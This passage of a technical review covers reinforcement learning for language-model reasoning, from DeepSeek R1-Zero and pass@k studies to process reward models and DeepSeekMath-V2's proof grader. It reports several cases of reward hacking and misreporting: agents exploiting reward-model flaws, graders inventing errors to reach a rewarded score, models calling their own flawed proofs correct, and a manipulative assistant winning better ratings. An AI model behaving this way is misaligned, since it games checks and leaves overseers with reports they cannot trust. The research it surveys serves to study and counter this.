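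Responses grew steadily longer, up to thousands of tokens, although neither rule rewarded length. Both length and accuracy jumped when DeepSeek raised the token limit at update 8,200, so the old limit had presumably been restricting both.

The model also went back over its work more often. Three people listed words that signal second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and the model's use of them rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after 8,000. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version stopped partway through its algebra, wrote "an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation.

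The word count is limited evidence of more checking, because the list includes "but" and "however", and any longer text will contain more of these. The spikes in "wait" also came at about the time the token limit doubled, and a model that writes "wait" has not necessarily found a mistake. The rise in accuracy is much stronger evidence, and DeepSeek's supplement attributes part of the rise to the model backtracking and trying alternatives when a first approach fails.

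### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to follow and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, the two main languages in the base model's training text. Neither rule rewarded staying in one language. The model was also poor at many other things people want from an assistant, because the run included only reasoning tasks.

DeepSeek therefore built R1 in stages. It sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept the correct and readable ones, and had a model and human annotators rewrite them in a conversational style. It trained R1 to imitate a few thousand of these, then used reinforcement learning with an extra reward for the share of reasoning in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this language reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores. DeepSeek then returned to imitation, using about 600,000 correct reasoning examples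 and 200,000 others. A last round of reinforcement learning added the preference rewards for general questions.

Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage. CNMO is a Chinese high-school olympiad, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and AlpacaEval uses a model judge to compare general answers. All figures are percentages.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
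|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After first imitation stage | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After reasoning RL | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After second imitation stage | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

This extra work made R1 a much better assistant but hardly improved its competition mathematics. R1-Zero still scored nine points higher than R1 on the Chinese olympiad. The largest loss came from training on the small first set of demonstrations. This fits DeepSeek's hypothesis about imitation, although Guo and colleagues attribute the loss to the size of the set.

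### Giving the base model more attempts

R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose fivefold, but accuracy doesn't show whether a model has learned to solve new problems or just solves the same ones more reliably. Yue and colleagues tried to distinguish the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If training had taught a model to solve new problems, it should have a higher pass@k than its base model however large *k* is.

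In mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion, with versions trained by RLVR. The trained models scored higher on every test when allowed one attempt per problem (*k* = 1), but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at *k* = 128. On the AIME, one trained model led by almost 30 points at *k* = 1, but its base model still overtook it with more attempts.

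Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found the same crossover when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. These are their pass@k scores, in per cent:

| Test and model | *k* = 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, base | 64.5 | 83.8 | 90.8 | 94.0 | 96.2 |
| MATH-500, trained | 77.5 | 84.6 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
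| AIME 2025, base | 7.4 | 16.0 | 26.4 | 36.9 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025, trained | 10.8 | 19.1 | 26.3 | 36.2 | 46.7 |

With many attempts, a model can get some answers right by luck. Random guessing at an AIME question, which has a thousand possible answers, would succeed at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, they took the questions that a model got right in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with at least one sound chain of reasoning. On the AIME the figure was five out of six, leaving aside one unclear case. So guessing doesn't account for most of the base models' successes, though the AIME sample is tiny. Some of the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME questions were long and contained the same kind of second thoughts that DeepSeek had seen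 increase in R1-Zero.

Yue and colleagues also found that base models assign reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. They conclude that current RLVR makes a model faster at finding correct solutions it could already produce but adds no new ones, whereas *distillation* (imitating a stronger model's outputs) can add some. DeepSeek's results are consistent with this. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, and 72.6% after imitating R1's examples instead.

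DeepSeek might agree about where the ability came from. In the supplement, it says the base model had seen so much mathematics and code that it could produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen. In early runs, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no real gains on the AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. The sharper disagreement is over whether the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Model size matters to that question, and the mathematics models in Yue and colleagues' comparison had at most 32 billion parameters, while R1-Zero had 671 billion.

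### The support theorem

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tried to prove that there is a ceiling. Write $q$ for the base model and $\pi_\theta$ for the trained one. The *support* of a model on a question $x$, written supp, is the set of correct answers to which it gives a probability above zero. (An "answer" here is the whole text, reasoning included.) Their theorem is that, for training on the model's own attempts,

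$$\text{supp}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)) \subseteq \text{supp}(q(\cdot \mid x))$$

The update uses only answers that the model has sampled, and a model never samples an answer with probability zero, so training can never reward such an answer. It follows that the trained model's pass@k cannot exceed the base model's as *k* goes to infinity.

But language models hardly ever give anything a probability of zero. The last step of the computation, called a *softmax*, turns scores into probabilities that are all positive. If every token in a 1,000-token proof has a probability of at least one in a million, the whole proof has a probability of at least $10^{-6000}$, which is tiny but not zero. Unless the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens, the base model's support therefore contains every correct answer, and the theorem rules out nothing. The corollary is uninformative too, because with unlimited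 attempts both models solve every problem that has a finite solution, so both limits it compares are 1.

The theorem's argument also assumes that a model learns each answer separately. But in a neural network, an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of many others, including answers to questions the model has never answered correctly.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge the softmax problem and offer a version with a threshold. They call an answer accessible only if its probability exceeds some small $\epsilon$, such as 1 in 10,000. For an update that mixes reward-weighted sampling with a share $\gamma$ of deliberate exploration, they bound the new probability of any answer $y'$ below the threshold:

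$$\pi_{\theta'}(y' \mid x) \le \gamma + (1-\gamma)\, e^{\beta} \left(\tau + \sqrt{2\delta}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the cutoff for rare answers, $\beta$ is the strength of the reward's influence, and $\delta$ is the largest permitted KL divergence from the base model before the update. Without exploration, $\gamma$ is 0. Since $e^\beta$ is at least 1, the right-hand side is then at least 1 once $\delta$ reaches 0.5, so the bound no longer limits the probability. Even a $\delta$ of 0.02 would let a rare answer rise to 20%. The KL divergence in real training is often much larger, and WebGPT's was about 12. R1-Zero's penalty tied it to the base model only until DeepSeek first replaced the reference model, after 400 updates.

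The threshold idea is still useful, because a training run has a limited number of attempts. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 turns up in about one group of 16 out of every 625. Until it does, the reward has nothing to strengthen directly. That makes the ceiling a matter of how much the developer samples and of what the model learns from neighbouring problems. (Tools change the picture again, since they can put text in front of the model that it could not have written.)

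### How training loses rare solutions

The theory has another gap. If training only re-weighted the base model's answers, it would multiply the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor of at least 1, so pass@k could not fall at any *k*. A later version of Wu and colleagues' paper proves this. It also gives a counterexample to the first version's theorem that such training always makes a model's answers less varied. In the counterexample, training raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 50%, which makes the answers more varied.

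The measured falls at large *k* must then have some other cause. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes them to small samples. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct attempt and so give GRPO no signal. Meanwhile, training on easier questions changes the parameters that all questions share and pushes the model towards the approaches it already uses most, so a rare correct approach can disappear before training ever rewards it. Zhou expects the damage to fall on questions that the base model solves between roughly 0.2% and 10% of the time, and a study of 3,000 questions showed that pattern.

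Chen and colleagues blame the same updates for a different reason. A single success in eight attempts suggests a success rate of about 1 in 8, and at that rate 256 attempts are almost certain to include a success. Further training on the question can't improve pass@256, but it keeps narrowing the model's range. In their run, the share of questions with at least seven of eight attempts correct rose from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, average accuracy on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

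The two remedies are nearly opposite. Zhou keeps the model close to the base model on questions where all eight of the base model's attempts fail, and trains normally on the rest. Chen and colleagues concentrate training on questions with few or no successes and make the wrong attempts less likely, which requires a method that, unlike GRPO, can still train the model when all eight attempts fail. Both report better scores than ordinary GRPO at large *k*. Their shared success is easier to understand if the main harm comes from continued training on questions the model can already solve, though Zhou's method leaves much of that training in place.

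### Longer training and new problems

The best-known early reply to Yue and colleagues was ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 NVIDIA project. According to Wu and colleagues, the ProRL team argued that earlier studies had focused on mathematics, where base models may already have had too much training, and that runs end too soon unless developers keep the model's outputs varied. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles that base models struggle with, the team's model stayed well ahead at large *k*.

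Wu and colleagues also tested the ProRL model on a set of dice puzzles. The base model solved none of the puzzles in one attempt, 48% within 1,024 attempts and all of them within 8,192. The ProRL model solved 18% in one attempt and all of them within 32. Wu and colleagues count this as preserving what the base model could do, which is correct by their definition. In practice, though, solving all the puzzles within 32 attempts instead of thousands is close to a new ability.

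Their counts of gains and losses are less favourable to RLVR. They gave Skywork-OR1-7B, another trained model, and its base model thousands of attempts at a range of mathematical and other tests. The trained model kept 2,685 of the problems its base model could solve, lost 86 and gained 26. Losses outnumbered gains in the totals for every model they report. The losses were small, at about 3% of what the base model could solve, but they don't fit the hope that training steadily widens the range of problems a model can solve. In one run, the balance worsened with more training. On olympiad problems, the trained model had gained 13 and lost 22 after 30 updates, and had gained 5 and lost 61 after 300, so the length of training can't fully explain ProRL's results.

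Chen and colleagues reply that a model can learn to solve new problems even as the total number it solves falls. They found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, while the model no longer solved a larger number that the base model had solved. Chance explains part of this. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time will still fail all 256 attempts 28% of the time, so the base model could already solve some of the "new" problems, and the trained model can probably still solve some of the "lost" ones.

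Their experiment with restricted updates is more convincing. When they trained only on questions with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both of the harder tests. Training only on questions with more successes tended to lower it, and the drop grew with the number of successes. But the gains from their full method are modest. At *k* = 256, it matched the base model on one test, beat it by 0.4 points or less on two, and beat it by 10 points (three problems) on AIME 2025.

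*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that training only improves skills the model already had, but that this can let it solve problems that were hopeless in practice. A long solution works only if every step is right, so its chance of success shrinks exponentially with its length. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves a 50-step problem about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. The dispute therefore looks partly verbal, because it depends on whether solving a new problem with old skills counts as a new ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can go beyond the base model, if the questions come in a suitable order.

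So far, evidence from models' internals favours the sceptics. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which outputs a model produced but did not reshape how it internally represented errors in arithmetic. This result covers one narrow skill and leaves open whether the same holds for choosing a proof strategy.

### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained models with rewards that were random or given for wrong answers, and some models still got better at mathematics. This makes it harder to say what the reward itself contributes. The effect was strong in the Qwen2.5-Math models, but the same rewards mostly failed to help models from the Llama and OLMo families.

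A random reward carries no information about which answers are correct, so if scores rise anyway, the training must be bringing out something the model could already do. Chen and colleagues suggest that part of the gain comes from the model learning to present its answer as the grader expects. Mathematics tests usually require the final answer in a marked box. When the researchers accepted a correct answer in any box, the base model's scores went up on every test.

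This weakens much of the evidence on both sides. Zhou trained a Qwen2.5 model, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and most of Yue and colleagues' mathematics models were Qwen2.5. In that family, a rise in single-attempt accuracy shows that the model learned from correct answers only if training with random rewards doesn't produce the same rise. The evidence for the crossover at large *k* is stronger, because Yue and colleagues also saw it in their Llama model.

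R1-Zero was not a Qwen model, but its base model may also have picked up some reasoning habits before this training, because DeepSeek found many answers written by OpenAI's models in the web pages it was trained on. To test whether this mattered, DeepSeek ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the version that Qwen's developers had tuned to follow instructions. On AIME 2025, whose questions did not exist when the model came out, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. Neither copied o1 reasoning nor remembered answers can explain the gap on AIME 2025. DeepSeek did not run a control with random rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewarding correct answers.

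## PRM800K and DeepSeekMath-V2, where the reasoning itself is graded

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for reaching the right final answer, so a flawed argument earned full marks if it ended in the right number. This method also can't grade proofs, because the question already states the conclusion. If a model is asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes, for example, only its argument can be graded. For both reasons, some researchers grade the reasoning itself, which they call *process supervision*. They call grading only the result *outcome supervision*.

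### Correct answers with wrong steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using a model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, the set of school problems. They measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems in which people found at least one wrong step in the written reasoning, or *trace*.

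One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out that he uses 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and got the correct answer, 12.

One version of the model learned from final answers alone, in a loop like STaR's that kept only the attempts with correct answers. Another imitated the worked solutions that people had written for the dataset, which the team counts as process supervision because the solutions show every step. Each version then made 96 attempts at every test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. The errors are percentages:

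| Training | Method of choosing | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers only | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | Process-trained reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |

The two kinds of training gave similar final answers, and training on answers alone needed far less human writing. But the model trained that way made many more mistakes in the reasoning behind its correct answers. The size of that gap is uncertain, because the trace figures come from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to mark an error and 31.7% if one was enough.

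The outcome-trained reward model did surprisingly well at reducing trace error. It was trained only on whether each attempt reached the right answer, yet its scores agreed with people's step-by-step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to check the final answer by working it out. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where wrong steps more often lead to well-rated results. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get better satisfaction ratings.

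### 800,000 labelled steps

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI repeated the comparison on MATH, a harder set of problems, with models built on GPT-4. It collected about 800,000 step labels, compared with the roughly 10,000 that Uesato and colleagues had collected. The labels cover 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and OpenAI released them as PRM800K. PRM stands for *process reward model*, a reward model that scores each step.

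People read the solutions one step at a time and marked a step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was acceptable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. For most of the data, they stopped at the first negative step. They could see the correct final answer but no reference solution, because OpenAI did not want to bias them towards one method.

A reward model learns little from obvious mistakes. The team therefore mostly collected labels on solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the PRM must have missed at least one mistake in each. In a smaller experiment, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen ones.

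The finished PRM estimates the probability $p_i$ that step $i$ is correct. The score of a solution with $K$ steps is the product

$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_K$$

For example, step scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.96 and 0.98 multiply to a solution score of 0.89. If the third step's score falls to 0.10, the solution's score falls to 0.09, so one bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. Multiplying also penalizes long solutions, since 30 steps at 0.98 each give only 0.55.

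In the main test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. A reward model picked one solution per problem, and a program checked that solution's final answer. Lightman and colleagues report that the PRM's picks were correct for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome-trained reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions per problem.

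The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of label. The team therefore ran a smaller version in which the large PRM replaced the human labellers and every small reward model was trained on the same solutions. The models trained on step labels still did better at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues argue that this is because step labels make credit assignment easier. Most attempts at hard problems contain an error somewhere, so knowing where an attempt first went wrong is much more informative than knowing only that it failed. They attribute the near-tie in DeepMind's final-answer results to the small number of step labels there.

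### Choosing solutions is different from training on them

OpenAI trained only the reward model on PRM800K and did not use the step scores to train the generator. The generator had already learned to write one step per line by imitating its own solutions that reached the correct answer, and it stayed fixed after that. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), is easy to misread on this point because it describes training a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning".

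As with WebGPT, reinforcement learning can exploit a reward model's mistakes far more than selection can. The 78.2% result shows that the PRM was good at picking from a fixed pool of solutions, but not that its scores would have stayed reliable through thousands of training updates.

Lightman and colleagues also argue that process supervision is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, but their experiment did not train the generator, so it could not test this. Uesato and colleagues warn that a written trace may not match a model's internal reasoning, and rewarding the content of a trace can make it a less reliable record of how the model reached its answer.

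### Step labels without people

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, removed the human labellers by judging a step according to where it leads. A model called the completer continues the solution from that step $N$ times. If $a_j$ is the answer at the end of continuation $j$ and $a^*$ is the right answer, the step's score is

$$y = \frac{\text{number of continuations with } a_j = a^*}{N}$$

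Suppose two people each buy a ticket for £8 and a drink for £3, and the question is what they pay altogether. One solution starts with the correct cost of a ticket and a drink, £11. If seven of eight continuations from this step reach the right answer, £22, the step scores 0.875. Another solution starts with a cost of £12. If seven of eight continuations double this to £24 and one corrects the mistake and reaches £22, the step scores 0.125.

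For convenience, the team trained its PRM on a cruder label, which counts a step as good if any of its eight continuations reaches the right answer. Both steps in the example would count as good. If the completer recovers from a mistaken step 10% of the time, that step will be labelled good about 57% of the time. On hard problems, correct steps can be labelled bad. If the completer succeeds only 5% of the time from a correct step, that step will be labelled bad about 66% of the time. The labels therefore reflect the completer's chance of success as well as the step's correctness, and they still require a final answer that can be checked.

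Even so, the labels were useful. The PRM reached 44.5% accuracy on MATH when choosing among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, compared with 40.4% for an outcome-trained reward model. Math-Shepherd also used step scores as rewards in PPO, which OpenAI had not done. This raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training the same model with an outcome-trained reward model gave 81.8% and 31.3%, so most of the improvement did not depend on scoring individual steps.

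### DeepSeek's case against step scores

Several Math-Shepherd authors worked at DeepSeek, which tried process reward models while developing R1 and then dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. General reasoning doesn't divide clearly into steps. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive at scale. Finally, DeepSeek expects the agent to learn to exploit a trained reward model's scores, so the reward model would need retraining, which complicates training as a whole.

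DeepSeek had similar trouble with tree search, in which a trained model scores partial answers to decide which to extend. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, and DeepSeek found it hard to train a scoring model good enough to keep the agent improving. DeepSeek still found step scores helpful for choosing among finished answers and for guiding a search. It presents its failures as lessons and does not claim that these methods can't work.

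The objection about defining steps is the easiest to address. OpenAI made its generator put each step on a new line, and in a task with many tool calls, each call is a natural step. Exploitation of the reward model is harder to avoid. Math-Shepherd's PPO results come from small models and do not show what would happen in a run as long as R1-Zero's. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns that agents trained directly on step scores can exploit systematic flaws in the reward model without reasoning any better.

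### A grader for whole proofs

In November 2025 DeepSeek returned to grading reasoning, this time with one score for a complete proof. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes proofs in ordinary language. Its grader reads the whole proof, lists the problems it finds and then gives a score, so nobody has to divide the argument into steps.

DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from contests on the website Art of Problem Solving and had an existing model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. The grader then learned by reinforcement learning. If the expert's score was $s$ and the grader's was $s'$, the grader's reward was

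$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

provided that its output followed the required format.

This reward has the weakness that the grader was meant to fix, because it can reward a correct result reached by faulty reasoning. If a proof divides by zero in its third line, the grader could miss that, invent an error in the fifth, and still earn the full reward by giving the proof the correct score of 0. DeepSeek therefore asked experts to score the grader's written analyses, and trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to do the same. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the grader's score. DeepSeek multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score, $R_{\text{meta}}$, so that a correct score with an invented reason no longer earned the full reward.

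The average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier measured that quality, so part of the rise may come from the grader learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

### Paying for an honest self-assessment

DeepSeek next trained the proof writer, using the grader as its reward model. In earlier tests, a model that had to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. The new training therefore asked for a proof followed by a self-assessment, and rewarded both:

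$$R = 0.76\, R_Y + 0.24\, \big(R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}\big)$$

Here $R_Y$ is the grader's score for the proof. $R_{\text{score}}$ now measures how close the model's score for its own proof is to the grader's, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the quality of the written self-assessment. If the format is right and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is 1, the rewards work out as follows:

| Grader's score | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
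|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

In practice, a false claim of correctness would usually score lower than the table shows, because the meta-verifier should also mark down the self-assessment that supports it. A model that has failed to find a proof scores best by admitting it, though a correct proof always scores higher than an admitted failure. The model can also raise its score by finding and fixing flaws before it commits to an answer.

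The formula doesn't reward the model for reporting how confident it is. Suppose a proof is either right or fatally wrong, and the model puts the chance that it is right at 60%. Scoring it 1 gives an expected self-assessment reward of 0.24 × 0.6 ≈ 0.14, scoring it 0 gives 0.24 × 0.4 ≈ 0.10, and scoring it 0.5 gives 0.12. The model therefore does best by giving the more likely score, which doesn't show the reader whether it was 60% or 99% sure. Both parts of the reward also depend on the grader's score, so neither penalizes a flaw that the grader misses.

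### Labels for harder proofs

As the proof writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find. The grader needed new training examples, but experts took longer and longer to label them. DeepSeek instead labelled new proofs by running the grader many times on each one and having the meta-verifier check every complaint. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no complaints from any run, the proof got a score of 1. DeepSeek discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

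In the last two rounds of training, this procedure supplied all the new labels, and DeepSeek reports that they agreed well with experts' judgements. It works because checking a reported error is easier than finding one. Repeated runs help when the grader sometimes notices a flaw. If each run independently has a 20% chance of catching it, the chance that 64 runs all miss it is less than one in a million. But all the runs come from the same model and share its blind spots, so more runs do not help with a flaw that the model never notices.

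### Competition results

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek combined the trained model with a search. The model wrote 64 proofs of a problem and checked each one with 64 analyses. In each round, DeepSeek kept the 64 best proofs and paired each with eight analyses, and the model wrote a revised proof for every pair, for a total of 512 new proofs. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

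Experts then marked the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and four and part of a fifth from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. Both results were at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a highest human score of 90.

These scores come from training and search together, so they don't show how much each contributed. DeepSeek also tested single attempts on 91 easier problems, where its model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every area of mathematics tested. DeepSeek's own grader marked those attempts, and the proof writer had been trained to score well with that grader, so the result is weaker evidence than the experts' marks.

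Even a correct proof may fail one of the 64 checks. If the grader wrongly objected to a sound proof 5% of the time, and the runs were independent, the proof would pass all 64 only about 4% of the time. Invented errors therefore hurt the search as well as training, which is another reason to have the meta-verifier.

### Proof graders in 2026

Rewarding a grader for right verdicts reached by bad reasoning can also ruin its training. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained graders with up to 32 billion parameters on 20,904 proofs, rewarding them for correctly judging each proof right or wrong. A random verdict is right half the time, so the training sometimes rewarded analyses full of repeated phrases, loops and abrupt conclusions. Once such text began to appear, the grader's output often collapsed within 5 to 10 updates.

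The team used a simpler remedy than a meta-verifier. A model judge cancelled the reward if the writing was garbled or repetitive, but it did not check the mathematics. The team also changed how much each token counted, because graders tended at first to accept proofs in a few words, and GRPO's usual weighting reinforced those short acceptances more than long explanations of an error. With both changes, the largest grader's accuracy on 238 human-labelled proofs rose from 72.5% to 82.4%, compared with 59% for accepting every proof.

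Models also did most of the labelling for that training set. Yang and colleagues kept a proof only when five judgements from three models all agreed, then had people check samples from each type of proof. They threw out 12 of the 30 types. In the types they kept, people agreed with the labels 94.3% of the time on average. The checking took under 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 for labelling everything by hand.

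*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) kept DeepSeek's idea of judging the grader's analysis as well as its verdict. It trained a 35-billion-parameter model as its grader, using rewards from a meta-verifier. The grader accepts a proof only if it passes eight separate checks. On held-out proofs, the grader substantially outperformed GPT-5.5 at a very high effort setting.

An openly released system has since scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, which was the gold-medal threshold. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) combined NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra with two versions they had trained further for proofs. The three models write, check and revise proofs in ordinary language, with no tools or internet access.

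Proofs in a formal language can be checked without a trained grader. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks them mechanically, so it rejects an invalid proof even if the argument sounds plausible. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean's checks to reward individual steps as well as the whole proof. This answers DeepSeek's objections about defining and judging steps, but only for mathematics that someone has first translated into Lean's language.

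## Self-Refine, SCoRe and TTRL, where the model checks its own answers

DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to assess its own proofs, but a separately trained grader scored each assessment for accuracy. Three earlier methods leave more to the model's own judgement. In Self-Refine (2023), a model criticises and rewrites its draft with no further training. SCoRe (2024) trains a model to revise its answers, using problems with known answers. TTRL (2025) trains a model without known answers by rewarding the answer it gives most often across many samples.

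### Writing, criticising and revising

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used separate prompts to make a single model write a draft, criticise it and revise it. The model repeats the criticism and revision up to four times, with its earlier drafts and criticisms in the prompt. In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, then criticised the loop as slow and suggested the formula N(N+1)/2, which the revised program used. The model's parameters don't change, so the improvement applies only to the current answer.

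The team tried this on seven tasks. These are GPT-4's scores:

| Task | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Making programs faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Making programs readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Using 20–30 given concepts in a text | 15.0 | 45.0 |

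The scores measure different things in different rows. In the conversation row, for example, each score is the percentage of head-to-head comparisons that version won, so the scores add up to 100.

The models' performance on mathematics hardly improved. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, which left it nothing to revise. The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers, so the models could often fix mistakes that they seldom noticed on their own.

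### When revision makes answers worse

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on the school maths problems in GSM8K had fallen from 95.5% to 89.0%, and Llama 2's from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only about a point on GSM8K, but from 75.8% to 41.8% on the multiple-choice questions in CommonsenseQA. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and asking the model to look for problems in its answer may push it towards one of them.

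Revision helps only if the model fixes more answers than it spoils. A model that is right 90% of the time has nine right answers for every wrong one, so it has to fix wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

Some earlier studies reported large gains because they used the reference answer to decide when to stop revising. Under that rule, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on CommonsenseQA. But each question has five options, so a model that picked an untried option at random whenever it was wrong would fix half its errors in two rounds and reach 87.9%.

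Huang and colleagues also found a problem with one of Self-Refine's tasks, writing a text that includes 20–30 given concepts. The prompt for the first draft did not clearly ask for all of them, while the feedback prompt asked the model to look for missing ones. When they reran the task with GPT-3.5, Self-Refine raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%, using seven calls to the model. A clearer first prompt reached 81.8% in one call, and adding Self-Refine to it lowered coverage to 75.1%.

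Self-criticism also takes extra model calls, which could instead be used to generate new answers. On GSM8K, a majority vote among nine answers from GPT-3.5 was right 88.2% of the time, while three copies of the model that criticised one another's answers reached 83.0% with the same number of responses. Huang and colleagues still think self-criticism can help with style or safety, where models are better at judging their own work.

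TextGrad, a 2024 method, applies written criticism to systems with several parts, such as a prompt, a search step and a final answer. A language model criticises the final output, then works backwards to criticise each part that contributed to it. A model uses these criticisms to rewrite the parts. TextGrad changes only text, not the model's parameters, although its name refers to gradients. It also depends on the quality of the criticism, unless the system includes an outside check such as program tests.

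### Why imitating corrections failed

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tried to teach a model the missing skill of correcting its own answers. The model answers a problem, reads an instruction saying that its solution might contain an error, and answers again. The instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong. During training, a program compares both answers with the known correct answer. After training, the model has to decide for itself whether its first answer needs fixing.

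The team first tried imitation, then settled on SCoRe. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 problems from MATH, with SCoRe in the last row. All figures are percentages of the 500 problems.

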